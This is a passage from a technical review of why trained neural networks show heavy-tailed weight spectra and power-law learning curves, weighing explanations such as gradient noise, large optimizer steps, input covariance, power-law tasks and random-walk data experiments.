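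The spectrum keeps changing after pretraining. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers, or on people's preferences between answers, spreads the representations out again. The models improve on data like those used for fine-tuning but become less robust on other data. Fine-tuning changes the data, and preference fine-tuning also changes the loss, so these results don't separate the effects of data and loss. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same architecture on texts that differ only in how unequal their token frequencies are, then repeat the comparison with a wider representation.

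## Heavy-tailed spectra of weight matrices

Weight matrices have spectra too, and before training these follow a known law. Take a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m\le n$, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the matrix is large, its nonzero eigenvalues have the density

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2\,(m/n)\,\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2\Big(1\pm\sqrt{m/n}\Big)^2,$$

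and almost none lie outside the two edges. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law. For 2,000 rows, 500 columns and $\sigma^2=1$, the aspect ratio $m/n$ is 1/4 and the edges are $(1-\tfrac12)^2=0.25$ and $(1+\tfrac12)^2=2.25$. The average eigenvalue is 1. Any two columns of such a matrix are nearly perpendicular, but the small overlaps among 500 columns add up, so the matrix stretches some directions much more than others.

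Training pushes some eigenvalues beyond the upper edge, and in many large networks the largest eigenvalues form a long tail that looks like a power law. The individual weights are light-tailed. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, treat this combination as the main fact a theory has to explain.

A heavy-tailed spectrum can come from correlations among ordinary-sized weights, because the eigenvalues of WᵀW depend on how the entries of the weight matrix W are arranged as well as on how large they are. If W is a four-by-four matrix of ones, these eigenvalues are 16, 0, 0 and 0. If we change the signs of six entries so that the rows become perpendicular, all four eigenvalues equal 4, although every entry still has size 1.

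### Phases, exponents and model quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney drew attention to these tails in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They sorted the spectra of trained layers into five phases and one extreme case:

- Random-like: the spectrum still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.
- Bleeding-out: a few eigenvalues spill over the upper edge.
- Bulk and spikes: some eigenvalues stand clearly apart from the random bulk.
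- Bulk decay: the bulk loses its sharp edge and begins to stretch.
- Heavy-tailed: the upper end resembles a power law, possibly with a cutoff.
- Rank collapse: many eigenvalues fall to zero.

They named the theory heavy-tailed self-regularization, because the spectra suggest that training restrains a network even when nobody adds an explicit penalty.

Martin and Mahoney measured the tail by fitting a density proportional to $\lambda^{-a}$ to the eigenvalues above a cutoff. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. The rank exponent of the previous section corresponds to $1/(a-1)$, so the $k$-th largest eigenvalue falls as $1/k$ for $a=2$ and more slowly, as $k^{-1/3}$, for $a=4$. For well-trained networks, they usually found $a$ between 2 and 4.

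The exponent attracted interest because it helps predict a model's quality without any training or test data. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, describe a 2021 study in which Martin, Peng and Mahoney multiplied each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results over the network. Among vision models of the same family, this average strongly predicted accuracy. Researchers have since used tail exponents to find layers that need more training and to decide how much to prune from each layer.

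### How much of the matrix stays random

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) doubt that the tails are power laws and emphasize how little of the spectrum changes during training. They studied small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and the larger image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. In every layer they tested, the spacings between neighbouring singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues) matched those of a random matrix. They also could not distinguish the entries of most eigenvectors from Gaussian noise. Only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues clearly departed from randomness.

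Tests of eight spectra for power-law tails rejected the power law in six. A fitted exponent is therefore a convenient summary of a tail, but the tail need not be a true power law. Distributions such as the log-normal or a power law with an exponential cutoff can look the same over the range of a weight matrix's spectrum.

The two groups agree on more than it seems. A matrix can have both a random bulk and a tail of larger eigenvalues, and Thamm and colleagues found such larger eigenvalues too. They also point out that passing their randomness tests doesn't prove that part of a matrix is useless. If a teacher network has random weights, a student that copies it perfectly has weights that look random, although they contain everything the student has learned.

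One of their experiments kept the data fixed and varied the training regime by changing an output multiplier like the one in the first section. A multiplier of 5 produced lazy training and left the spectrum of the layer they examined almost unchanged. A multiplier of 0.5 produced feature learning and more large eigenvalues than usual. Test accuracy was 50.4% with lazy training, 52.7% with feature learning and 55.2% with the ordinary multiplier of 1. The large eigenvalues thus depend on how the network is trained, and a network can learn a good deal without them.

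### Gradient noise

The oldest explanation starts from the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the steps fluctuate. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and squared error, and learns from one example $(x,y)$ at a time with step size $\eta$. Each step changes the weight to

$$w-\eta\,(xw-y)\,x=(1-\eta x^2)\,w+\eta xy.$$

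The example determines the factor that multiplies the old weight. Suppose $\eta=1$, and $x^2$ is 3 for one example in five and 0.5 for the rest. The factor is then −2 or 1/2. Usually the weight shrinks, but now and then it doubles, and an unlucky run of examples makes it enormous. Harry Kesten studied such recursions in 1973. If the targets are noisy, so that the weight never settles, the probability of finding $|w|$ above a threshold $u$ falls roughly as $u^{-q}$, where $q$ solves

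$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|1-\eta x^2\big|^{q}=1.$$

Here $\tfrac15\cdot2^2+\tfrac45\cdot(\tfrac12)^2=1$, so $q=2$ and the tail is heavy. Halving the step size makes the factor −0.5 or 0.75, so multiplication always shrinks the weight and the heavy tail disappears.

The inputs in this example take only a few values, so the heavy tail doesn't require heavy-tailed noise. This matters because measurements of gradient noise disagree. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports tails lighter than any power law, and notes that this is compatible with heavy-tailed weights. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in a small language model trained on web text. Neither measurement shows whether multiplication produces heavy tails in the weights.

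The recursion makes individual weights heavy-tailed, and a matrix of independent heavy-tailed entries also has a heavy-tailed spectrum. The stronger objection is that in large trained networks, only the spectrum is heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues add that Kesten's mechanism, in the form studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. Hodgkinson and Mahoney had themselves developed the noise explanation in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), which showed how heavy-tailed weights can arise but left the spectra to future work. A similar recursion might act directly on the eigenvalues, but nobody has worked this out.

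### Large steps without noise

Heavy tails can develop without minibatch noise. *From Spikes to Heavy Tails* (Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed this by training on the whole dataset at every step. The student is a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, trained on 2,000 examples. The inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and the teacher is a smooth nonlinear function of a single input direction. Neither the input covariance nor the teacher contains a power law.

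The researchers fixed the output weights and trained the hidden layer with full-batch gradient descent or full-batch Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum almost unchanged, and it took a rate of about 2,000 to push one eigenvalue out of the bulk. Adam produced such a spike at rates thousands of times smaller.

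The difference follows from the size of Adam's first step. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its magnitude, so the first step changes every weight by about the same amount, in a direction set by the gradient's sign. The gradient of this network is close to a single column of numbers times a single row, so its signs form the same pattern. A 1,500-by-1,000 matrix of ones and minus ones with this pattern has a single nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{1{,}500\times1{,}000}\approx1{,}225$. The starting weights have variance 1, and their largest singular value is about $\sqrt{1{,}500}+\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx70$. Up to a constant factor, a learning rate of 1 therefore adds a singular value of 1,225, far above the bulk. A rate of 0.1 adds 122, still enough for a spike, and a rate of 0.01 adds only 12. In the experiments, the two higher rates produced a spike after one step and the lowest did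 not.

With more steps, the spike spread into the bulk. At a learning rate of 0.2, there was one spike after the first step, the bulk had begun to decay by the fifth, and a heavy tail appeared around the fiftieth. A rate of 1 produced a heavy tail within 10 steps, while a rate of 0.1 took about 10,000. At 0.01, there was no heavy tail after 10,000 steps, but one appeared after about a million. Gradient descent with a rate of 2,000 also produced a heavy tail in 10 steps. Full-batch Adam produced one within 10 steps in VGG11 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks trained to classify real images.

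The optimizer produced a heavy tail even though the inputs had a flat covariance and the teacher had a single direction. Relative to those two data statistics, the tail was clearly created by learning. Training did depend on the teacher, since the first spike points in the teacher's direction, but one direction can't account for a whole tail of eigenvalues.

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, ran the matching comparison, with the same data, network and starting weights throughout:

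| Optimizer | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | Bulk and one spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

They also proved that the bulk stays the same in the limit of large networks if gradient descent takes small enough steps. The total distance the weights travel is then too small relative to the size of the starting matrix to change the overall distribution of eigenvalues, although a few eigenvalues could still escape the bulk. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds that what SGD accumulates from a teacher adds spikes to a Marchenko-Pastur bulk.

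How long the tail takes to form is the subject of Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*. Across 330 full-batch runs, Liu measured the gap $\Delta_1$ between the spike and the bulk after the first step, and the number of steps $\tau$ until a heavy tail appeared. With $d$ inputs, the best fit was

$$\tau\approx C\,\Delta_1^{-0.63}\,d^{\,0.77}.$$

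Doubling the gap cuts the waiting time by about a third, and doubling the number of inputs lengthens it by about 70%. The fit explains 68% of the variance among the runs that developed a tail, so these figures are approximate.

In Liu's study, Adam and a close variant, AdamW, produced heavy tails, but gradient descent never did at the learning rates tested. The apparent conflict with Kothapalli and colleagues may come from Liu's stricter definition, which required a spectrum to pass several tests, including one that excludes spectra dominated by a single spike. The same matrix could therefore count as heavy-tailed in their study but not in Liu's.

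Liu also proved that Adam doesn't automatically spread a spike. If every gradient is a multiple of the same column times the same row, every update keeps a single direction, however long training lasts. For a tail to form, the gradients must change direction during training. Liu measured such changes before the tails appeared, but didn't derive them from the teacher and the data. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) still call the dynamical origin of structure in weight spectra an open problem.

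### Covariance of the inputs

The most popular explanation is that weight matrices may inherit their heavy-tailed spectra from the data, since photographs and text have covariance matrices with power-law spectra. Hodgkinson and colleagues give a condition under which this happens. If a trained matrix has the form $\Sigma^{1/2}M\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix with a power-law tail and $M$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the trained matrix has the same tail exponent as $\Sigma$.

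Surveys of published models show that different architectures trained on the same dataset have weight spectra with different exponents, so the dataset can't be the only cause. But the surveys don't show that architecture is responsible, because published models with different architectures usually also differ in learning rate, batch size, optimizer, length of training and weight decay. Their matrices also have different shapes, which moves the edge of the random bulk and can affect the fitted exponent. The experiments on step size and optimizer are better evidence of what matters besides the dataset.

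The theory of Nakamuta and Teramae in the previous section suggests when the input covariance would matter. Dividing their formula for the hidden layer's variance by the input variance $\lambda_k$ leaves the mean square of the weights for each component. If only the first layer learns and their constant $\kappa$ is 1, this is

$$\sigma_w^2+\mu_k\big(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ comes from the random start and $\mu_k$ is the squared strength of the teacher. At the end of training the bracket equals 1, and the input covariance has dropped out. The weights then reflect the teacher alone.

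In this simple linear network, the input covariance can produce a power law in the weights, but only while training is unfinished. Suppose $\lambda_k=1/k$ and the teacher is equally strong in every direction (all $\mu_k=1$). At time $t=100$, components far beyond rank 100 are still being learned, and their learned part is about $(100/k)^2$. With $\sigma_w^2=0.0001$, the learned part exceeds the random part up to rank 10,000. The weights therefore follow an approximate power law over nearly two orders of magnitude in rank, with twice the exponent of the input spectrum.

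### A power law in the task

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the power law in the teacher rather than in the input covariance. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The main student is a two-layer network that squares the input of each hidden unit and adds the results. Its output depends on the weights only through the matrix $W^\top W$, so the weight spectrum describes the learned function directly. The teacher has a matrix $S^*$ of the same kind, whose $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-b}$.

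The student doesn't see $S^*$. It has a limited number of examples, with random noise in the targets, and training includes weight decay. Defilippis and colleagues calculated the spectrum of the best solution, meaning the one with the lowest training loss including the penalty. It has a simple recipe:

1. Add noise to the teacher's matrix, giving $S^*+\delta Z$, where $Z$ is a random symmetric matrix. The level $\delta$ depends on the noise in the targets and the number of examples.
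2. Subtract a fixed amount $c$ from every eigenvalue. This amount reflects the weight decay.
3. Replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose the teacher's eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and $\delta=0.1$. The noise alone produces a bulk of eigenvalues between −0.2 and 0.2. A teacher eigenvalue $s$ stands out from this bulk only if it is larger than $\delta$, and it then appears at $s+\delta^2/s$. The first nine stand out, at 1.01, 0.52 and so on down to 0.201, and the rest cannot be distinguished from the bulk. If weight decay subtracts 0.2 without changing $\delta$, it removes the bulk and leaves nine eigenvalues, the first two of which are 0.81 and 0.32.

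With few examples, then, the student shows a handful of spikes even though the teacher has a power law. As the number of examples grows, both the noise and the effect of weight decay shrink, and more of the teacher becomes visible. Eventually the student's whole spectrum has a heavy tail with density exponent

$$a=1+\frac1b,$$

which is 2 for $b=1$. The same teacher and network produce rank collapse, spikes, a bulk with spikes or a heavy tail, depending on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay. These are close to the phases that Martin and Mahoney described.

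In this setting the heavy tail must come from the task, since the inputs have no preferred directions. Changing the teacher's exponent changes the student's, so the exponent is inherited from the targets. Weight decay and sample size determine how much of the inherited tail is visible. The optimizer plays no part because the theory describes only the best solution. Part of the derivation uses formulas outside the range where they have been proved, but simulations with up to 800 inputs agreed closely with the theory.

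More evidence points to the task. Meng and Yao, in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning* (2021), sorted trained spectra into types. Wang and colleagues report that Meng and Yao found a relation between the difficulty of a classification problem and the emergence of heavy tails. A difficult problem may require more directions, as a teacher with a slowly falling spectrum does. It may also require larger changes to the weights, which would favour the step-size explanation. The types also varied with the layer and the batch size, so difficulty is not the only factor.

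### Structure in the model itself

The remaining proposal is that the architecture and training restrict the form of the trained matrices, and that this restriction produces heavy tails. It relies on a property of random matrices called eigenvalue repulsion. The two eigenvalues of the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&r\end{pmatrix}$ differ by

$$\sqrt{(p-r)^2+4q^2}.$$

The two eigenvalues can be close only if $p-r$ and $q$ are both small, which is unlikely in a random matrix. If the matrix must be diagonal, $q$ is always zero, so the eigenvalues are close whenever $p-r$ is small. Restricting a matrix therefore weakens the repulsion between its eigenvalues.

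Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the eigenvalues of an $N$-by-$N$ matrix by the probability density

$$\prod_i e^{-V(\lambda_i)}\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|^{\kappa/N},$$

where $V$ keeps the eigenvalues within a plausible range and $\kappa$ sets the strength of repulsion. An unrestricted symmetric matrix has $\kappa=N$. For very large $\kappa$, repulsion holds the eigenvalues in a rigid arrangement with sharp edges, and the result is the Marchenko-Pastur law. For small $\kappa$, they behave more like independent random numbers, so a few can lie far from the rest. The researchers call the result the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, by analogy with particles whose random motion overwhelms the forces between them.

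They calculated how much repulsion, measured by $\kappa$, remains under various restrictions, for matrices with one row for each combination of an example and an output. With 100 examples and 10 outputs, $N$ is 1,000. Without restrictions, $\kappa$ is also 1,000, and for diagonal matrices it is 0. If the eigenvectors must be built from one set of patterns over examples and another over outputs, $\kappa$ is about 10. Earlier work suggested that real networks have roughly this structure.

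In the full model, three factors contribute to heavy tails. The first is correlation in the data, which enters through the covariance of the targets, not of the inputs. The second is the "temperature" of training, which measures how randomly the optimizer searches. As it falls, training concentrates on the best solutions. The third is structure, which reduces the freedom of the eigenvectors. None of these requires heavy-tailed matrix entries, which is an advantage over the model based on gradient noise.

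The evidence for it comes from a small version of AlexNet, which Hodgkinson and colleagues trained with different batch sizes, always to a training loss below 0.01. Their distribution matched the spectra in all five phases, but they fitted $\kappa$ to each spectrum instead of calculating it from the network's structure. All the networks had the same architecture, so the experiment shows an effect of batch size more directly than an effect of structure. It also doesn't rule out a role for gradient noise, which grows as batches shrink, even if Kesten's recursion describes that role wrongly. A decisive test would be to change a layer's structure, keep the data and optimizer the same, and predict the new $\kappa$ before measuring it.

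### Why the tail predicts quality

A heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't by itself make a network perform well. Wang and colleagues started a network with weights drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. After training, its weights still had a heavy-tailed spectrum, but its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. In another experiment, where the teacher had five directions, networks trained with Adam had heavy tails and the lowest error, and the eigenvectors in the tail pointed largely along the teacher's directions. These results suggest that heavy tails accompany good performance when they contain what the network has learned about the task.

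Heavier tails do not always go with better performance either. The networks of Kothapalli and colleagues did best with fitted exponents between 2 and 2.5, and learning rates that made the tails heavier still, with exponents below 1.8, did not improve them. Liu found no steady relation between the heaviness of the tail and the test error. In the theory of Defilippis and colleagues, a student with too little weight decay can learn more of the teacher's directions and still perform worse, because it also fits more noise.

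Two recent theories offer explanations for the correlation. In 2025, Martin and Hinrichs proposed a semi-empirical theory based on the statistical mechanics of learning. It addresses how the spectra of trained layers relate to how well networks generalize, not why the tails form.

Wilson and colleagues started from Bayesian statistics. They asked how probable the correct targets are, given the features in a network's last hidden layer and averaging over all possible output weights. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, and a low value indicates useful features. If the network fits its training data exactly with the smallest possible output weights, one can calculate the free energy from the final weight matrix alone, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data. With the best choice of one regularization constant, it equals

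$$\frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}$$

plus a constant. Four eigenvalues of 1 give 0, the lowest possible value. The eigenvalues 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8 have the same arithmetic mean but give 0.21. So the measure doesn't reward heavy tails as such.

The connection with tails depends on assuming that trained spectra follow the high-temperature distribution. For large $\lambda$, its density is a power of $\lambda$ times $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the tail has an exponential cutoff. For a given $\kappa$, the free energy is lowest at one value of $\kappa/\beta$. Below that value a heavier tail lowers the free energy, and above it a lighter tail does. When the smallest eigenvalues are near zero, raising $\kappa$ with $\kappa/\beta$ fixed at that value lowers the free energy further. But $\beta$ then rises in proportion, so the average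 eigenvalue stays the same and the spectrum becomes narrower. The theorem supports a weaker claim about heavy tails than the paper's title suggests.

The same distinction explains why the two papers that use this distribution appear to contradict each other. Hodgkinson and colleagues associate heavier tails with a smaller $\kappa$ because they keep the average eigenvalue fixed, whereas Wilson and colleagues associate heavier tails with a larger $\kappa$ because they keep $\beta$ fixed.

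The free energy of the final layer had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across many published ImageNet models, and it outperformed the older tail measures. It failed for vision transformers and for models that use dropout just before the final layer. For language models, the correlations were −0.66 among six Pythia models and −0.77 among six Qwen3.5 models. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude with only six models. The models in each family also differ mainly in size, which affects both accuracy and the shape of the weight matrices.

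During training, the correlation between the free energy and the test error was above 0.92 for the image classifier ResNet50 and above 0.96 for two Pythia models. But the researchers set the regularization constant using the point in training where the test error was lowest. When they recalculated the constant from the weights at every stage, the correlation for the image classifiers was poor. Without information from the test set, developers can't yet use the free energy to decide when to stop training.

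### Which causes are sufficient, and which are necessary

| Proposed cause | Is it sufficient? | Do heavy tails occur without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise | Only by making the entries heavy-tailed, which doesn't match large networks | Yes, in full-batch training |
| Large steps | Yes, in two-layer networks with a one-direction teacher | Yes, after very long training with small steps |
| Input covariance | In a linear theory, while training is unfinished | Yes, with equal variance in all directions |
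| Power-law task | Yes, in shallow networks with enough examples | Yes, with a one-direction teacher |
| Structure in the model | The model fits, but no experiment isolates the structure | Unknown, since every network has some structure |

Large training steps and a power-law task can each produce a heavy tail on their own. Large steps create the tail during training, while a power-law task produces a tail inherited from the targets, so the spectrum alone isn't enough to tell where a heavy tail came from. None of the first four causes was necessary for a heavy tail in the small networks where researchers removed them.

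For large language models, the evidence comes from weights that others had already trained. Liu scanned the finished weights of Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B to check the diagnostics, and Wilson and colleagues fitted their distribution to successive stages of Pythia's training. None of these studies trained language models that differ in only one of the five proposed causes. Several of these causes are present at once in such models, which typically learn with AdamW from small random batches. Their text also has a power-law covariance, and predicting the next word depends on a great many features of very unequal importance. Only changing the causes one at a time would show which of them shape the tail.

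## Power-law learning curves with and without power-law data

The test loss, a trained network's error on new examples, is a single number and not a representation. It belongs here because researchers often take its decline as evidence about the structure of what networks learn. In language models and many other networks, the loss is close to

$$L(N)=E+A\,N^{-\alpha_N}\qquad\text{or}\qquad L(D)=E+B\,D^{-\alpha_D},$$

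where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data. The constant $E$, which can differ between the two formulas, is the loss that remains however large $N$ or $D$ gets. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times as much data cuts the rest of the loss to a tenth. With an exponent of 0.1, it cuts it only to 63%. A popular explanation is that the curve inherits its power law from one in the data, such as Zipf's law.

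### Skills with power-law frequencies

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give this argument its simplest form. They suppose that prediction requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and each example requires only one. Let the $k$-th most common quantum have the frequency

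$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{\zeta(1+a)},$$

where the constant $\zeta(1+a)$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If every missing quantum adds the same amount $c$ to the loss on the examples that require it, a network that has learned the $n$ most common quanta has an excess loss of

$$L_n-L_\infty=c\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{c}{\zeta(1+a)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk=\frac{c}{a\,\zeta(1+a)}\,n^{-a}.$$

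For $a=1$, a network with the ten most common quanta fails on 5.8% of examples, and one with the hundred most common fails on 0.6%.

Relating $n$ to parameters or data requires assumptions about the learner. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and $\alpha_N=a$. If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it, the rarest one it learns satisfies $Dp_n=\tau$. Then $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+a)}$, and $\alpha_D=a/(1+a)$. For $a=1$, the same frequencies produce an exponent of 1 in parameters and 1/2 in data.

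Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, follow a matching law. In 2020 Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan split the error of these methods into contributions from the eigenvectors of the features. Each unlearned eigenvector contributes its variance times the squared strength of the target along it. If this product falls with rank $k$ as $k^{-(1+a)}$, the eigenvectors beyond rank $n$ leave an error proportional to $n^{-a}$, by the same sum. Feature learning, which kernel methods lack, can change exponents, as it does in the spectra of activations.

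Michaud and colleagues tested their argument on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with $a=0.4$. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Averaging the loss over all subtasks produced a smooth power law. So power-law frequencies are sufficient to produce a power-law learning curve if the learner picks up common skills first. However, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts $\alpha_N$ accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

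The evidence for language models is thin. Michaud and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models without the constant $E$ and got $\alpha_N=0.083$, which implies that skill frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.083. To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicts well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) included $E$ in the fit and got nearly twice the $\alpha_N$, which raises the predicted exponent for the skills to between 1.1 and 1.2. The group sizes are consistent with either prediction, so they hardly test the theory. The loss on most tokens also improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so either most tokens depend on many skills or learning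 doesn't happen in discrete steps.

### A random walk without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues then removed the power law from the data. They used random walks on an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of being linked. The graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so a node has 13 neighbours on average, and few nodes have many more or fewer. Each step of a walk moves to a neighbour of the current node, chosen uniformly at random. A two-layer transformer learns to predict the next node, with each node treated as a token. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

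The loss followed power laws anyway, with mean exponents of 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data. Barkeshli and colleagues compared these fits with exponential curves that also level off at a constant. The exponential fits had a mean squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

A better fit than an exponential is only weak evidence for a power law, because an exponential levels off so quickly that many slowly decaying curves would fit better. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents depend on which points are included in the fit, and that the random-graph results required a careful search over training settings.

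### What counting predicts

Part of the result has a simple explanation. Predicting the next node means learning a table of transition probabilities, which can be estimated by counting. A probability estimated from $D$ observations typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt D$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of such errors, so the excess loss falls as $1/D$.

In a walk of $D$ steps, a node $v$ with frequency $p(v)$ receives about $D\,p(v)$ visits. If it has $\deg(v)$ neighbours, counting leaves an excess loss of $(\deg(v)-1)/(2D\,p(v))$ at that node. The average over the walk, for a graph with $V$ nodes and $M$ edges, is

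$$\sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\deg(v)-1}{2D\,p(v)}=\frac{2M-V}{2D},$$

or about 49,000/$D$ for this graph. The node frequencies cancel, because the estimates for rare nodes are worse but matter less. Once every transition has occurred many times, the exponent is therefore 1 whether or not the node frequencies follow a power law.

This power law comes from ordinary sampling error, but a different learner could avoid it on the same data. A learner that assumed from the start that all neighbours of a node are equally likely would only have to find out which nodes are neighbours. For a node with 13 neighbours, counting has an excess loss of 0.06 after 100 visits, and the chance that the walk has never moved to a particular neighbour is one in 3,000. After 200 visits, the excess loss from counting has halved, while the chance of a missing neighbour has fallen to one in nine million. The loss of a learner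 that assumed equal probabilities would thus fall almost exponentially. Relative to the frequencies in the data, learning creates the power law, because the counting learner estimates every transition probability separately.

The transformer's data exponent is 0.75, lower than the 1 that counting gives. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that it may be lower because they trained with a single pass through the data, so less data also meant fewer training steps.

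Counting doesn't explain the exponent in parameters, and limited capacity probably doesn't either. The narrowest transformer Barkeshli and colleagues used, with 128-dimensional embeddings, has about a million embedding parameters for 106,584 transition probabilities. They point out that small models often could represent the solution but fail to learn it, and that using the best possible optimizer for each model size might remove the power law in parameters. The power law would then be a product of the optimizer, whereas in the quantization model it comes from the limited capacity of small networks.

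### More complicated graphs and simpler language

The same study trained two-layer transformers on a range of other data:

| Training data | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Same size, unequal transition probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Scale-free graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
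| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Word pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the walks with unequal probabilities, the likelihood of a transition falls exponentially with its rank, so there is still no power law. In the scale-free graph, the share of nodes with $k$ neighbours does follow a power law, falling as $k^{-3}$, and a few nodes are very common. Neither change affected the exponent in data much.

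The scale-free graph is a weaker test of inheritance than it appears. The walk visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours and is equally likely to move to any of them, so every transition has the same frequency, $1/(2M)$, just as in the Erdős–Rényi graph. If the transitions are the skills the network has to learn, the frequencies of the nodes follow a power law but those of the skills do not.

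Changing the size of the graph had a much larger effect. With 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges, the loss fell faster than $1/D$. That slope may describe the stage at which the network learns most of the table, rather than its behavior with unlimited data. The power law in parameters also fit only three times better than the exponential here. Still, the exponents ranged from 0.68 to 1.36 on graphs without any power law, which is hard to explain if they are inherited from an exponent in the data.

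The word-pair data come from a random walk on a graph of 50,257 tokens, with transition probabilities calculated from counts in web text. The pair frequencies follow a broken power law. Text sampled from small transformers is more complex than the word-pair data but simpler than real text. Nearly all of the fall in the parameter exponent occurs between word pairs and the output of a one-layer transformer, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady fall as complexity increases. The exponents in the last two rows are indistinguishable, given standard deviations of about 0.1.

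The learner may affect the exponents as well. Most of these experiments used a recipe that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width. With the standard recipe, the parameter exponent on web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the recipe may not explain the whole difference.

### The form and the exponent

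These experiments refute the claim that a power-law loss requires power-law data, at least over the range of sizes the researchers could fit. The quantization argument could still be right about language, since power-law data can be sufficient for a power-law loss without being necessary. Barkeshli and colleagues also leave open the possibility that power laws develop in the network's activations and then shape the loss.

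The exponent is a separate question. It changed when the data changed and the learner stayed nearly the same, so it depends on the data in some way, but the random graphs have no data exponent from which to derive it. The fitted range is a problem for both questions because the graph has a finite number of transitions. A network could in principle learn all of them, and the fitted exponent of 0.75 may describe the approach to a different law.

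A softmax can also produce a power law during training. In the earlier example of two contexts that fix a word's gender, the difference vector grew as $\ln(1+2t)$. The loss is therefore $2/(1+2t)$, a power law in training time, even though the dataset has only two contexts. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) develops a similar mechanism, in which gradients fade as a power law when a softmax learns a sharply peaked distribution. It reports exponents close to 1/3 for language-model losses. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes more broadly that whole classes of models share fixed exponents, and that data and architecture change only coefficients such as $A$ and $B$.

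### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses different data statistics to defend inheritance. It examines how far back a model can use context to predict the next token, and how much the prediction improves with more context.

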